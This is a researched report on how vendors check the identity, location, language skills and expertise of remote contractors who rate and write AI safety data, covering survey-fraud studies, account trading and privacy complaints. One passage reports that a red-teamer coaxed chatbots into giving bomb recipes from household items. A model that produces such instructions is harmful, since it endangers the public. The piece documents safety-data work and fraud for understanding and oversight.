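# Verifying the claimed expertise and language skills of remote safety-data contractors

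## What do safety-data contractors do, and what do they claim about themselves?

Safety-data contractors produce and judge the material that AI developers use to teach models how to handle harmful, dangerous or sensitive requests, and to test how they respond. They are paid by the task or by the hour and usually work at home. The companies that recruit them, called vendors, sell the results to developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Vendors often hire contractors without meeting them, so they depend heavily on what contractors say about themselves, for example that they speak Swahili, trained as a nurse, or are the only person using their account. Verification means finding out whether such claims are true.

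In one small job of this kind, a rater, meaning a contractor who judges model outputs, might have to pick the better of two chatbot answers to a mother who writes in Spanish that her four-year-old is *constipado* and asks what she can give him. The first answer discusses fluids, fever and paracetamol, and the second suggests a laxative. In Spain the word normally means that the boy has a cold, while in much of Latin America it means that he is constipated, so the rater has to work out from the rest of the message which Spanish the mother speaks. The rater also has to judge whether the dose suits a child of that weight and which symptoms should send the family to a doctor that night. The developer also has rules about how far a chatbot should go in giving medical advice, which even a native speaker or a paediatrician would have to read.

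Questions about self-harm require an even finer grasp of the language. *Quitarme de en medio* can mean getting out of the way or killing oneself. A rater with classroom Spanish may see nothing wrong with an answer that assumes the harmless meaning.

### The kinds of work

Comparing and ranking answers is the most familiar task. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI's contractors do this with real ChatGPT conversations. They read the user's prompt, summarise what they think the user wants, and then rate and critique a set of generated answers. They are also instructed to escalate anything "with potential safety concerns".

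Other contractors label a single conversation as acceptable or not. The screenwriter Ruth Fowler (2026) described such a project first-hand in *I Work in Hollywood*, for WIRED. She checked each chat against a rulebook, scored the chatbot's reply from 1 to 5 and typed a justification, preferably copied word for word from the scoring guidelines. The users asked whether their feelings were justified and whether they were lovable. Fowler has a degree in English literature, and the vendor had hired her as a "generalist".

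She also did red teaming, which means attacking a model to find where its safeguards fail. She coaxed models into giving bomb recipes that used household items. This takes different skills from judging answers. A red-teamer has to think like someone with bad intentions and, when working in a second language, know the slang and euphemisms such a person would use.

Contractors write as well as judge. Contrary Research, which publishes company analyses for investors, distinguishes model answers, which are complete responses for a model to imitate, from rubrics, which are lists of criteria for scoring responses, with credit for partly correct ones. Another AI model can apply a rubric, so one contractor's rubric may be used to grade many answers that no human reads.

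Some contractors also review other contractors' work. On a video-captioning project, unseen reviewers graded Fowler's work from 1 to 5, and managers recruited new reviewers from among the best-scoring annotators. A colleague who had done the job told her that the promotion brought no extra pay. A reviewer's high scores as an annotator are some evidence of careful work, but they don't show that the reviewer holds a particular qualification, such as a nursing licence.

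### From a judgement to a model's behaviour

When a rater picks one answer over another, that choice is recorded as preference data. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a separate model that scores answers. They adjust it until the answers raters chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. In the usual method, the gap between two scores represents how likely a rater is to prefer one answer to the other. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a gap of two points means about an 88% chance that the rater prefers the higher-scoring answer.

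The developer then has the chatbot write new answers, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more likely. The reward model stands in for the raters on questions none of them saw. The Spanish comparison is used only as a record that the rater preferred one answer to the other. Unless the developer gives some raters more weight, a paediatrician's choice counts the same as a guess.

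Safety data overlaps with preference data; a comparison of two replies to a suicidal user, for example, is both. Developers use safety data for training and testing. They train the chatbot on example answers so that it learns when to refuse and how to respond to someone in distress, and they can use harm labels to train a separate filter that blocks dangerous text. To test the finished model, they run it on difficult prompts kept out of the training material and count the harmful replies. Contractors often decide which replies are harmful.

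### Who sees what along the supply chain

Developers used to deal more directly with the people doing this work. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers build and document their training data, reports that Anthropic's researchers in 2022 mainly used American workers on Amazon's task marketplace, Mechanical Turk. These workers were "master-qualified", a status Amazon awards for past performance on the site rather than for a degree. The researchers favoured the most prolific workers and did not filter by any direct measure of label quality. By 2024, when it released Claude 3, Anthropic said it worked with several data work platforms "responsible for engaging and managing data workers".

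AI companies now commonly use labour middlemen to find professionals. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes Mercor, Surge, Outlier and similar firms as filling this role for companies such as OpenAI and Meta. Sometimes the customer also owns part of the middleman. SOMO, a Dutch research organisation that studies multinationals, notes that large technology firms invest in data vendors. Meta took a 49% stake in Scale AI in June 2025. OpenAI and Google later ended their dealings with Scale, according to Contrary Research.

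A developer at the top of the chain writes or approves the instructions and receives the labels. Most of what it knows about the people who produce those labels comes from the vendor. *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence* (2025) argues that such outsourcing lets AI producers avoid responsibility for managing and supervising data workers while still benefiting from their work. It also makes verification harder, because the developer has the greatest need for competent raters but is the least able to observe them directly.

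The vendor holds the fullest file, with the contractor's résumé, interview and payment details. It also has money at stake. Mercor pays contractors by the hour and adds a margin, about 35% in early 2024 according to Contrary Research, so every hour that it rejects or never fills is revenue lost. (It could lose far more if a client discovered bad data, which pulls the other way.)

The next layer below the vendor is the platform, the website where contractors log in and pick up tasks. It may belong to the vendor, as Outlier belongs to Scale AI, or be an independent marketplace. A platform can record logins and the time spent on each task, but a login is only indirect evidence of who is using the account. *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) describes low-paid work of this kind, in which people at home take small tasks from global sites such as Appen and Microworkers as independent "work providers".

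Contractors see the conversation but little of its context. Cox found that OpenAI's reviewers do not get the user's name but sometimes get a summary of the user's earlier chats, which may include where the user lives. That summary could show which meaning of *constipado* the mother had in mind. Fowler's managers called the customer only "The Client". Fowler herself was identified as ri611 on one platform and by a string of sixteen letters and digits on another.

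### How many people, and at what pay

Estimates of the workforce vary widely because they measure different things. Oxford Economics' *The economic impact of the data annotation industry* put the number of "flexible earning opportunities" in the United States at nearly 200,000 in 2024. Scale AI commissioned that study, as The National reported in *An Oxford Economics report says that AI data annotators are a 'key enabler of AI growth'* (2025). One person can also hold several of these opportunities; Fowler had twenty contracts on five platforms in eight months. *Teaching AI to think* (Cunningham, 2026), an article for the payroll company Deel, gives a figure of more than 70,000 AI trainers worldwide at the end of 2025. That can hardly be the whole workforce, since Contrary Research puts Surge AI's network alone at about a million annotators.

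Mercor's claimed network is far larger than the number of contractors it reportedly pays each day. Its chief executive, Foody (2026), wrote of "more than five million experts in our network getting paid" to train models in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reported that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. If both figures are right, fewer than one in a hundred network members earn anything on a given day, and those who do earn roughly $133 each. That is about an hour and a quarter of work at the average rate of $105 an hour that Mercor gave Fowler's magazine. None of these counts separates safety work from other work.

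On its web page *The human experts behind frontier AI*, Scale AI advertises "millions of experts" in more than 120 countries, who together cover over 65 languages and 370 fields. It calls them "verified" and says they include alumni of every Ivy League university. All of this could be true even if most people in the pool did not attend an Ivy League university. A developer buying five hundred ratings of Spanish medical answers needs to know who gave those ratings.

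Pay depends on specialism, and at least as much on the platform. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, compiled by a job board from the platforms' public listings, gives these median advertised rates for 4 December 2026:

| Work | Lowest-paying platform, per hour | Highest-paying platform, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Red teaming and AI safety (roles open to US residents) | $50 (Mercor) | $150 (AfterQuery) |
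| Medicine and nursing | $37 (Invisible) | $180 (Handshake AI) |
| Law | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) | $141 (IXO) |
| Finance and accounting | $18 (Volga Partners) | $180 (Surge AI) |
| Software and IT | $30 (Rise Data Labs) | $110 (IXO) |
| Roles listing English | $12 (OpenTrain AI) | $160 (Alignerr) |

Across all platforms, the median pay for red teaming and safety roles open to US residents was $90, but individual offers go higher. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing a Bloomberg report, lists up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys and $170 for condensed matter physicists.

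Data workers who answer surveys report earning less than the advertised rates. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study of 160 data workers in the United States by the Communications Workers of America, a labor union, found a median wage of $15 an hour. The study did not sample Mercor's lawyers, so both sets of figures can be accurate.

These differences give people a reason to exaggerate. Fowler's rate went from $52 to $70 an hour when a vendor took her on as an "expert" instead of a generalist. Location can affect pay even more. In law, medicine and finance, the best-paying platform on the job board's worldwide list advertises 25 times the rate of the worst-paying one, partly because the two hire in different countries.

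### Five claims that can be false

Suppose the question about the four-year-old goes to an account whose profile describes a paediatric nurse in Madrid. The person using the account makes five separate claims by taking the task.

The identity claim is that the person doing the work is the person who registered. It is false if the nurse lends her login to her brother, even if he is also a paediatric nurse, or if a stranger buys her account. There is a black market in such accounts. The location claim is that she is working in Spain. It is false if she has moved to Manila without saying so, to keep the higher Spanish pay rate, even though her Spanish and her nursing skills are just as good there.

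Her Spanish may fall short in a subtler way. Someone who grew up in Bucharest and trained in Madrid may handle a ward round with ease and still miss what *quitarme de en medio* can mean. Her nursing licence may be invented, a problem that surfaced in reports on Scale AI's Bulba Experts project, or it may be real but she has spent fifteen years in orthopaedics. She also claims to do the work unaided. Even if her profile is accurate, she may paste both answers into a chatbot and submit its verdict. Vendors have dismissed contractors for doing this.

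Vendors have to check these things separately. Contrary Research describes Mercor's process as including an identity check, a background check, a tax form that depends on residency and a 20-minute video interview with an AI interviewer. The identity check can match a face to a passport, but it doesn't show whether that person can judge a child's dose of paracetamol. Living in Madrid makes good Spanish more likely but doesn't establish it. The interview samples what a candidate can do on one day, and Mercor applies a successful result to other compatible roles, so it may still be relying on that day's performance for work done much later.

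A false identity undermines other checks. If a nurse's brother does the rating in her place, her licence and interview are not evidence about the person doing the work. Passing the identity check, however, confirms none of the contractor's other claims. The claim to work unaided is hard to verify because it covers every task, whereas a vendor can examine a degree once. A contractor who works unaided all morning may stop doing so when a deadline approaches.

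A contractor who has told the truth on all five counts can still be assigned unsuitable work. In the union's survey, 87% of respondents said they regularly received work for which they had no adequate training.

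## How often are claims of expertise false, and why?

The best measurements of false claims come from paid online surveys, where researchers face much the same problem as data vendors. A researcher who wants to question army veterans or parents of small children advertises to strangers, pays the suitable ones, and mostly has to take their word for who they are.

### Lying to qualify

The cleanest experiment asked people about flu vaccination. In *Association Between Financial Incentives and Participant Deception About Study Eligibility*, Fernandez Lynch, Joffe and colleagues (2019) offered a one-minute survey to members of a nationally representative American panel, randomly split into seven groups of about 325. In the control group, anyone who had ever had any vaccine qualified, so nobody had a reason to lie about having had a flu vaccine in the past six months, and 52.2% said they had.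 The figure was 62% or 63% in the three groups told that only recently vaccinated people would qualify and get paid, and between 42% and 47% in the three told that a recent flu vaccine ruled them out.

Because people were randomly assigned to the seven groups, the true vaccination rate should have been about the same in each. In one group that could earn $5 for being vaccinated, the share who claimed to be vaccinated was 10.9 percentage points higher than in the control group. The extra claims must have come from unvaccinated people, who made up about 47.8% of the group, so roughly 23% of the unvaccinated people lied (10.9 ÷ 47.8). Across the six groups other than the control, the estimated share of ineligible people who lied ranged from 10.5% to 22.8%.

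Offers of $10 and $20 drew no more lies than offers of $5. *The ethical permissibility of financial incentives*, a January 2026 paper, still relies on this result. That finding may not carry over to data work, where falsely claiming a nursing licence could be worth thousands of dollars. But someone posing as a nurse has to keep up the pretence for weeks, while a survey-taker only has to tick a box.

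Rates can be higher on Mechanical Turk. *Do imposters threaten data quality?* (Drummey and Kan, 2018) reports two studies there with explicit eligibility rules, in which 55.8% of one sample and 21.8% of the other had misrepresented themselves. These are shares of the whole sample, whereas the vaccine figures are shares of ineligible people only. The impostors were as attentive as the other participants, so a vendor that only screens out careless workers will keep them.

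Hiding eligibility criteria has limited benefit because people work them out. *Lie for a Dime* (Chandler and Paolacci, 2017) found in four Mechanical Turk studies that a substantial number of participants lied about things like their demographics or the products they owned. Some lied because the study stated its criteria, while others had inferred the criteria from being turned away earlier or from similar studies. Similarly, a contractor who loses a project after answering "no" to a question about medical training learns to answer "yes" next time.

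Wessling, Huber and Netzer describe a study that sought Mechanical Turk workers who had written more than ten Yelp reviews. Almost 900 people started the study, but all but 33 dropped out when asked for a screenshot as proof. Some of the dropouts were probably real reviewers who couldn't be bothered or didn't want to show a stranger their account.

### Soldiers who had never served

An army career resembles a professional qualification more than a flu vaccine does. For *Fraud in Online Surveys*, Bell and Gift (2022) paid a well-known market research firm to find current and former members of the US Army. They first asked respondents a question about saluting, which tested whether they knew the order of ranks and that enlisted soldiers salute first. They then asked about respondents' careers, including their highest rank and where they had been deployed.

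Of the respondents, 43.3% got the saluting question wrong. Another 35.5% got it right but described careers that federal law or Army rules make impossible, and 3% described highly improbable ones. The remaining 18.2% looked genuine.

The saluting question largely stopped working partway through the first round. From 17 April 2021, the share of respondents who passed it and then gave an impossible career jumped from 15.4% to 65.9%. A wrong answer ended the survey immediately, so people could tell which question they had failed, and they may have shared the answer or tried again. For the second round, Bell and Gift let people who failed continue for a while before the survey ended. In that round 62.7% failed the question, compared with 30.6% in the first. A different supplier provided the second round's respondents, so the design change may not explain the whole difference. At least 73 responses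 also looked like the work of one person or group returning repeatedly. Because the 81.8% is a share of responses, the share of dishonest people could be lower.

### People who say yes to everything

Some people make false claims with very little thought. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, reports a Pew Research Center survey of 11,114 American adults who had signed up to take online polls. Of these, 8% said they had served on a Polar-class icebreaker (only two were ever built), 10% said they had visited the International Space Station, and 18% made at least one of four such claims. In an earlier Pew experiment, 12% of opt-in respondents under 30 claimed to be licensed to operate a nuclear submarine.

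According to Mercer, some of these people answer at random and others say yes in case it makes them eligible for something. A vendor's sign-up form with a long list of specialisms encourages the same behaviour. One defence is to hide which specialism is needed. *Beyond the Prank* (2026), an interview study of people who deliberately waste scammers' time, advertised for such people in general without mentioning that it needed specialists in technical-support scams. Three of its 146 applicants claimed expertise in every kind of scam on the form, and the researchers rejected them. Vendors can't do this as easily, because an advert offering a specialist rate, such as $120 an hour for paediatric nurses, has to name the specialism.

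People may describe themselves inconsistently even when they aren't paid for a particular answer. *Software Engineering User Study Recruitment on Prolific* (2022) describes a search for programmers on Prolific, a site that supplies research participants. Of those who completed the survey, 33% contradicted their own earlier screening answers, though some may have misread a question or learned a new programming language in the meantime.

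### Worse figures, and harder to read

In *Managing Sophisticated Fraud in Online Research*, Mozaffarian, Norris and Kenney (2025) judged 89.2% of 3,561 responses fraudulent in a study that paid parents up to $70. While they recruited only online, 31 of 879 responses came from eligible people. They later put up paper flyers in childcare centres and other places around Massachusetts, and this local recruitment produced 147 of the study's 228 eligible responses. They had also moved the study to their home state and removed the detailed criteria from the flyers, so it is hard to say which change helped most.

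NORC's *Fraudulent respondents and bots in nonprobability surveys* (2026), a literature review by a research organisation at the University of Chicago, cites estimates of 15% to 30% fraud across the market research industry. It also describes a survey of American beekeepers in which only 4% of 2,622 responses were legitimate. Researchers have more reason to write about a survey ruined by fraud than one that went well, so the published cases probably overstate the usual rate. Many of the false responses also come from bots or from one person entering hundreds of times, rather than from people claiming degrees they don't have.

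A platform's reputation can also go out of date. Peer, Rothschild and colleagues (2022), in *Erratum to Peer et al. (2021) Data quality of platforms and panels*, confirmed that participants from Mechanical Turk were more likely to behave dishonestly than those from Prolific or CloudResearch. *A Crisis of Unverifiable Data* later examined the internet addresses behind 4,225 Prolific responses and found that signs of fraud rose rapidly from autumn 2024 to that winter, with up to about 40% of responses looking suspicious. Five standard quality checks had missed the problem. An odd internet address is evidence about a person's location or identity, and only indirectly about their expertise.

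### Why rare skills are the hardest to take on trust

When a skill is rare, false claims to have it can outnumber true ones even if few applicants lie. Suppose that 1,000 people apply to a vendor, and 20 of them are toxicologists and say so. If 5% of the other 980 falsely say the same, that adds 49 people. Of the 69 self-declared toxicologists, only 20, or 29%, are genuine.

In general, if *p* is the share of applicants who have a skill and *f* is the share of the rest who falsely claim it, the genuine share of claimants is *p* ÷ (*p* + *f*(1 − *p*)). The table shows how quickly this share falls as the skill gets rarer, with *f* at 5%, as above, and at 20%, near the top of the range in the vaccine experiment.

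| Applicants per 1,000 who have the skill | Genuine share of claimants if 5% of the rest lie | Genuine share if 20% of the rest lie |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 95% | 83% |
| 200 | 83% | 56% |
| 20 | 29% | 9% |
| 2 | 4% | 1% |

This is how most answers to a screening question can be honest while most of the people who pass it are impostors, as the subtitle of Chandler and Paolacci's paper puts it. It also helps explain the Army result. About 7% of Americans have served in the military. If the survey reached a typical cross-section of Americans, and everyone who had served qualified and took part, a third of the others would have had to lie to make 82% of claims false. Fewer people have served in the Army than in the military as a whole, so a smaller share of liars would have been enough.

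An advert for nurses attracts nurses, so a vendor's applicants are not a cross-section of the population. If half of them are nurses, even an unsupported claim to be one is fairly reliable. Claims are less reliable for the rare combinations of skills that safety work sometimes needs, such as an emergency doctor who can read Tigrinya slang. A thousand applicants may include two such people or none, and if there are none, every claim to be one is false.

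Even an imperfect check helps a great deal. Suppose the vendor gives its 69 toxicologists a test that all the genuine ones pass and nine in ten impostors fail. About 25 people pass, and 20 of them (80%) are genuine. If the answers leak, as the answer to the saluting question may have, the genuine share falls back towards the 29% it was before the test.

### The Bulba Experts case

Bulba Experts was a Scale AI programme that trained Google's AI systems, and its contributors were supposed to be authorities in their fields. In June 2025 the business magazine Inc. reported on the programme, using internal Scale documents and interviews with former contractors. Landymore recounts Inc.'s findings in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, an article for the news site Futurism.

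According to the documents, contributors flooded the programme with "spam" between March 2023 and April 2024, a term that covered "writing gibberish, writing incorrect information, GPT-generated thought processes". Supervisors were advised to run entries through ZeroGPT, a tool that tries to detect text from ChatGPT. Memos and guidelines also called for refusing or removing contributors from particular countries, including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela. Such bans would have excluded qualified people, such as a competent Kenyan physicist, and might not have stopped determined spammers, since some of those Scale caught came back by using a VPN, which disguises a user's location.

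A former contributor said that many people lacked the advanced degrees the work often called for, and that Scale "just hired everybody who could breathe". A former queue manager, whose job was to review and approve contributors' work, said that clients asked for people with certain degrees but nobody verified the degrees, and that contributors often weren't native English speakers. Plenty of non-native speakers write excellent English, so that alone is weak evidence of bad work. The manager also recalled that the team that assigned contributors once "dumped 800 spammers" into the manager's group, where they spammed every task.

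A Scale spokesperson told Inc. that the story was full of inaccuracies and that the documents showed "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers".

The evidence for the spam is fairly strong, because it comes from Scale's own documents and Scale's reply assumes there was spam to remove. The claim that nobody checked degrees rests on former workers' recollections, and Scale's statement, at least as Landymore quotes it, doesn't address degrees. The two problems need different remedies. A reviewer can spot gibberish in seconds, but a fluent, confident and wrong answer about a child's dose of paracetamol looks just like a right one to a reviewer who, like the contractor, isn't a nurse or doctor.

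It is not known how much bad work reached Google, or whether any of it went into a model. Former contractors said that spammers often got paid for nonsense, but Scale could have paid for work and then discarded it. Landymore wonders whether the spam might explain the poor quality of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, but nothing in the reporting connects the two.

### What each side has to gain

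Contractors can earn more by overstating their expertise. Fowler's move from generalist to expert added $18 an hour, or $360 for a twenty-hour week. Some people can earn far more by appearing to live in another country or by buying somebody else's account. Work is also unreliable. Eastern Eye reports that some of Scale's workers described uneven earnings and tasks that could disappear without notice. Contractors who have just lost a project have good reason to claim skills they lack, because an honest profile may leave them without work.

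Vendors lose money while they check. If a client wants a hundred nurses by Monday and the vendor has confirmed only forty licences, it can deliver forty nurses or fill the other sixty places without checking licences. With a mark-up of 35% on a wage of $70 an hour, a hundred contractors working twenty hours a week bring in $49,000 a week before the vendor's other costs. Leaving sixty places empty loses the vendor $29,400 of that each week. Subcontracting makes it easier to skip the checks, because each company can assume that another has done them. NORC's review mentions gaps in fraud prevention that arise from chains of vendors and subcontractors, and the firm that Bell and Gift hired had used several suppliers, with similar results from each.

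A more respectable reason for vendors to hesitate is that strict checks drive away honest people. In the Pew survey, researchers tried keeping only respondents whose names and addresses they could match to a commercial list of voters. This removed 64% of the sample, and most of those removed were genuine. Those who refused to give their details were less likely to be bogus, with 3% saying yes to ten or more of fifteen yes-or-no questions, compared with 12% of those who agreed. A nurse may likewise refuse to upload her licence to an unfamiliar website out of sensible caution.

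A company can recruit real experts and still have other people do the work. *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership*, an essay on the sociologist Antonio Casilli's website, describes a year-long investigation by the outlet Africa Uncensored into Scale's recruitment of "AI tutors". Thousands of highly qualified people sat idle for months while others kept doing the tasks for minimal pay. The essay argues that the qualified recruits were there for show, to attract investors. That is a judgement about motive, and a sudden drop in demand could also leave experts idle.

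Developers have reason to stop false claims of expertise, since they pay for the data and suffer if it is bad, but they can't easily see what they are buying. Imagine two vendors that both offer ratings by nurses. One spends $100 checking each licence and includes the cost in its price, and the other checks nothing. If the developer can't tell the two sets of ratings apart, the only difference it sees is that the second vendor charges less. Economists call this a market for lemons, after the bad used cars that push good ones off the market when only the seller knows which is which.

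The threat of losing a large client should help, but only if the client finds out and cares enough to leave. Google left Scale only after Meta, a direct competitor, bought a stake in Scale, more than a year after the period the Bulba documents cover.

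## How do vendors check who is doing the work?

Vendors have too many contractors to meet in person, so they leave most identity checks to software. The privacy group noyb, in *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*, puts the number of contractors on Outlier alone at more than 900,000. If the paediatric nurse in Madrid registered honestly and then let her brother do the work, each check would support some part of her profile, but most would not detect him.

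### From the phone number to the screen recording

*Scams and Shadow Workers*, an investigation by AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that studies automated systems, describes how people join Outlier. They give a name, address and phone number, confirm the number, and then add identity and tax details and a payment method, usually PayPal. Confirming a Spanish number shows that someone with access to that phone is taking part in the registration. A valid tax number shows that a taxpayer of that name exists. Together they lend some support to the identity and location claims, but a Spanish phone can also be used abroad, and neither check shows who will do the tasks.

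A passport or identity card gives the vendor an official name, a date of birth and a face for later comparison. It is much stronger evidence that the nurse exists than a phone number is. But a passport establishes nationality rather than residence, so her Spanish passport remains valid if she moves to Manila. Her brother can also upload a photo of it as easily as she can.

Vendors also ask for a selfie or a short video. Face-matching software compares it with the photo in the identity document and calculates a similarity score, and the contractor passes if the score is above a threshold. Raising the threshold rejects more impostors who look similar to the person in the photo, but also more honest contractors whose photos are old. A liveness test then looks for signs that a real person is in front of the camera, rather than a printed photo or a recording. Outlier uses an outside firm, Persona,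 for its identity checks.

Passing both tests is good evidence that the passport's owner was in front of a camera for a minute or so, but not that the owner does the work afterwards. The tests work much better against someone using a stolen passport than against someone who has an arrangement with its owner, because the owner can pass them and then hand over the login. Neither test measures the contractor's nursing expertise or Spanish.

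When the nurse logs in, the platform can see some details of her device and her internet address, which roughly indicates where she is connecting from. This is the main evidence for her claimed location, and it can also reveal that one laptop is running forty accounts. But people can disguise their location, and the Kenyan workers whom AlgorithmWatch interviewed undercover all said they could get round Outlier's location blocks. The signals can also make an honest worker look dishonest, for example if the nurse lives in Madrid but spends a month with her parents in Bucharest. And they can't distinguish her from her brother if he uses her laptop at her home.

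Repeating the face check during the work can catch some people who are working on someone else's account. *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Scale's privacy policy allows the company and Persona to collect selfies, ID images and recordings at sign-up and periodically afterwards. A surprise check catches a hired worker only if the account's owner can't get to the camera in time. Suppose the owner manages it half the time and each check is independent. The chance of passing three in a row is then 0.5³, or about 13%. An owner who shares a flat with the worker might manage it 95% of the time, which raises the chance to 86%. Repeated checks should therefore work fairly well when the owner and worker live far apart, but badly when they live together.

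Some projects record contractors' work sessions. Popular AI (2026), in *The people training AI say they're being surveilled*, describes an Outlier notice dated 19 August 2026 that allows the company to take images of a contractor's screen about once a minute and sometimes to record video. The images can show how long someone worked and whether a chatbot was open in another tab. Scale says this tool can't capture webcam footage, so it doesn't show who is working. Eastern Eye quotes a source as saying such software is meant to ensure accurate pay, and it is better suited to that than to proving identity. Typing and mouse movements might reveal a change of user, but a person's typing also changes with a new keyboard or a sore wrist.

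### Accounts for sale

AlgorithmWatch reporters Michael Bird and Nathan Schepers found people using Facebook to trade accounts on Outlier and similar platforms, including Prolific. One advert led them to a WhatsApp group of about 1,000 members. The man who ran it had a Kenyan phone number and claimed to have ready-to-use, verified Outlier accounts from the United States, Canada and the Philippines.

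The reporters joined under a Spanish name, "Bartolome", with a Spanish phone number. A member called Felix, whose number was Kenyan, asked for Bartolome's details to open an Outlier account in Bartolome's name. Felix made his connection look Spanish and began the registration, and Outlier sent a text message to the Spanish phone. When Outlier then asked for photo ID, the reporters broke off contact. They had shown that someone abroad could get past the phone check with a local resident's help, but had not tested whether the document and face checks would have stopped him. Felix said he got ten such accounts a day, but the investigation did not confirm this.

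Bartolome also tried to buy an account. A seller called Rehan asked $70 for one that he said paid $35 an hour. The reporters paid the $70, then another $30 for extra software. Rehan then asked for $50 more and never handed over the login. The price might have made a buyer suspicious, because the account would have earned it back in two hours at the advertised rate. Some sellers are evidently scammers, so the number of adverts is a poor guide to the number of shared accounts.

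In a second experiment, the reporters posed as "Tudor", a Romanian looking for people to work on Outlier accounts for 40% of the earnings. One man in India offered to sell him access to an Indian account for $25. Tudor also spoke to six people from Kenya. One of them, Victor, said the owner of a Canadian account was already giving him 50%. If an account pays $35 an hour, a 40% share gives the worker $14 and the owner keeps $21.

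Victor showed Tudor a Canadian account that he said he had used the week before. Jonathan, from Nairobi, supplied images from an Italian account, with dates and project names. These are the best evidence in the investigation that shared accounts reach paid projects. However, people who want a job have a reason to embellish, and AlgorithmWatch does not report confirming the images with Outlier. A third man, Mugo, said he managed a team of workers and that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. He couldn't work out how it had caught him. If he was telling the truth, Outlier's detection works against at least some large operators. An American student in Germany who worked for Outlier told the reporters that the company had begun to ban significantly more people.

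AlgorithmWatch asked Outlier whether it could be certain that the people who signed up were the ones doing the tasks. Outlier did not answer directly, but said that "every contributor must pass identity verification before accessing work", that it used "real-time behavioral signals and fraud detection", and that it investigated suspicious accounts. An account's owner could pass every check personally and then rent the account out, and Outlier's statement would still be true.

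Seven people who replied to an advert can't show how common account sharing is. Not all sharing involves criminals, and AlgorithmWatch notes that family members sometimes take turns on one account. Outlier's own bonuses may encourage this. Thomas Le Bonniec, a sociologist who studied the platform for the research group DiPLab, told Reuters that Outlier offered $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours, according to Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026). That is about one task every seven minutes without a break. Some tasks are shorter than that, but where they aren't, the obvious way to earn the bonus is to share the account with others in the household.

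### Good work under a false name

The person an account owner hires may be good at the job. Jonathan said his expertise was in mathematical problem-solving. Remotasks, another Scale platform, had a large operation in Kenya until March 2024, so many people there have experience of the work. The sociologist Antonio Casilli found that data labellers generally earn little for their level of education and mostly live in low-wage countries, AFP (2025) reported. Victor told Tudor that poor work gets accounts suspended, which gives account owners a reason to choose carefully. None of this shows that Victor or Jonathan was competent. Both described their own skills to a stranger who might pay them, and claims of this kind often turned out to be false in the surveys of soldiers and vaccinated people.

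If Jonathan solved the mathematics problems correctly, it may matter little to the developer that the solutions came from Nairobi rather than Italy. It matters more for judgements that depend on where the rater lives or what language she grew up with. Suppose a developer wants to know whether people in Spain find an answer about self-harm acceptable, and buys 100 ratings from accounts registered there, but hired workers in Kenya produce 30 of them. If 80% of the raters in Spain approve of the answer and 50% of those in Kenya do, the developer will record 71% approval as the Spanish view. Every rater may have answered honestly and carefully, but 30 of the ratings are listed under the wrong country.

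The account's history also becomes unreliable. The owner may have passed the Spanish test and the hired worker may have earned the good scores on medical tasks, so the file describes a Spanish-speaking medical specialist when neither of them is one. A vendor that uses this file to choose raters for the question about the four-year-old will get someone who lacks at least one of those skills. The hired worker could also read the summaries of users' earlier chats without having agreed to keep them confidential.

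### What the checks cost honest contractors

On 27 October 2026 noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, each on behalf of an individual Outlier worker. Two went to Austria's data protection authority and one each to the authorities in France, Italy and the Netherlands. DiPLab, the French association Intérêt à Agir and the security researchers Reversing.Works supported the complaints. *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the complaints accuse Scale of putting trackers on workers' devices, subjecting workers to unlawful biometric checks through Persona, and ignoring their requests for copies of their own data.

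The tracking accusation has the most technical evidence. The complaints say that up to 19 trackers follow people while they work, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Reuters report, and that keystrokes and mouse movements are among the things recorded every few seconds. DiPLab found that the resulting file could be turned into a video replay of an entire session. EconoTimes reports that the Dutch complaint relies on a recording of one worker's network traffic on 22 May 2026, which showed connections to LinkedIn, Google and several companies that analyse how people use websites. The French complaint says that one of these companies, Fullstory, logs keyboard and cursor activity.

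Hetzscholdt (2026) published a ChatGPT-6 summary of the case in *On 27 October 2026 privacy group noyb filed five GDPR complaints*. It lists DiPLab's evidence as about 35 interviews in 13 European countries, browser traffic from 11 workers and 94 instruction manuals. Traffic from 11 workers can show that certain connections took place, but the sample is too small to show how many of Outlier's workers the same tracking affects. According to the summary, a traffic recording also shows only what left the browser, not whether the worker had agreed to it or what the recipient did with the data.

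According to the complaints, Outlier repeated biometric checks without explanation and broke EU rules. Four workers also reportedly asked for their data between December 2025 and May 2026, and none got an answer. It should be fairly easy to check this last claim against message records.

Scale replied on 28 October that the allegations were "unfounded and inaccurate". It said it disclosed its practices, required contributors' consent, and used its tools to verify identity, prevent fraud, protect confidential projects and pay people accurately. It described the screen recorder as a separate tool that contributors switch on themselves for some projects. But Popular AI found that Scale's notice for that recorder gives "legitimate interests", rather than consent, as the legal ground for screen monitoring under the GDPR. That ground requires weighing a company's needs against a person's rights.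 Contractors may refuse to be monitored, but then they can't do paid sessions on the projects that require it.

Preventing fraud reasonably justifies some of this. A vendor that never checked a worker's face after sign-up would be easy to fool, and AlgorithmWatch's findings give Scale good reason to check. The justification is far weaker for advertising trackers, because a connection to LinkedIn doesn't show whether the nurse or her brother is typing. Lisa Steinfeld Leiser, a lawyer at noyb, asked why LinkedIn or Facebook should know which tasks people were working on.

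Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* objects more broadly that data labellers work under algorithmic surveillance, often without knowing who they work for, as happened to Ruth Fowler. Identity checks of this kind let the vendor learn a great deal about the contractor without revealing anything about its customer.

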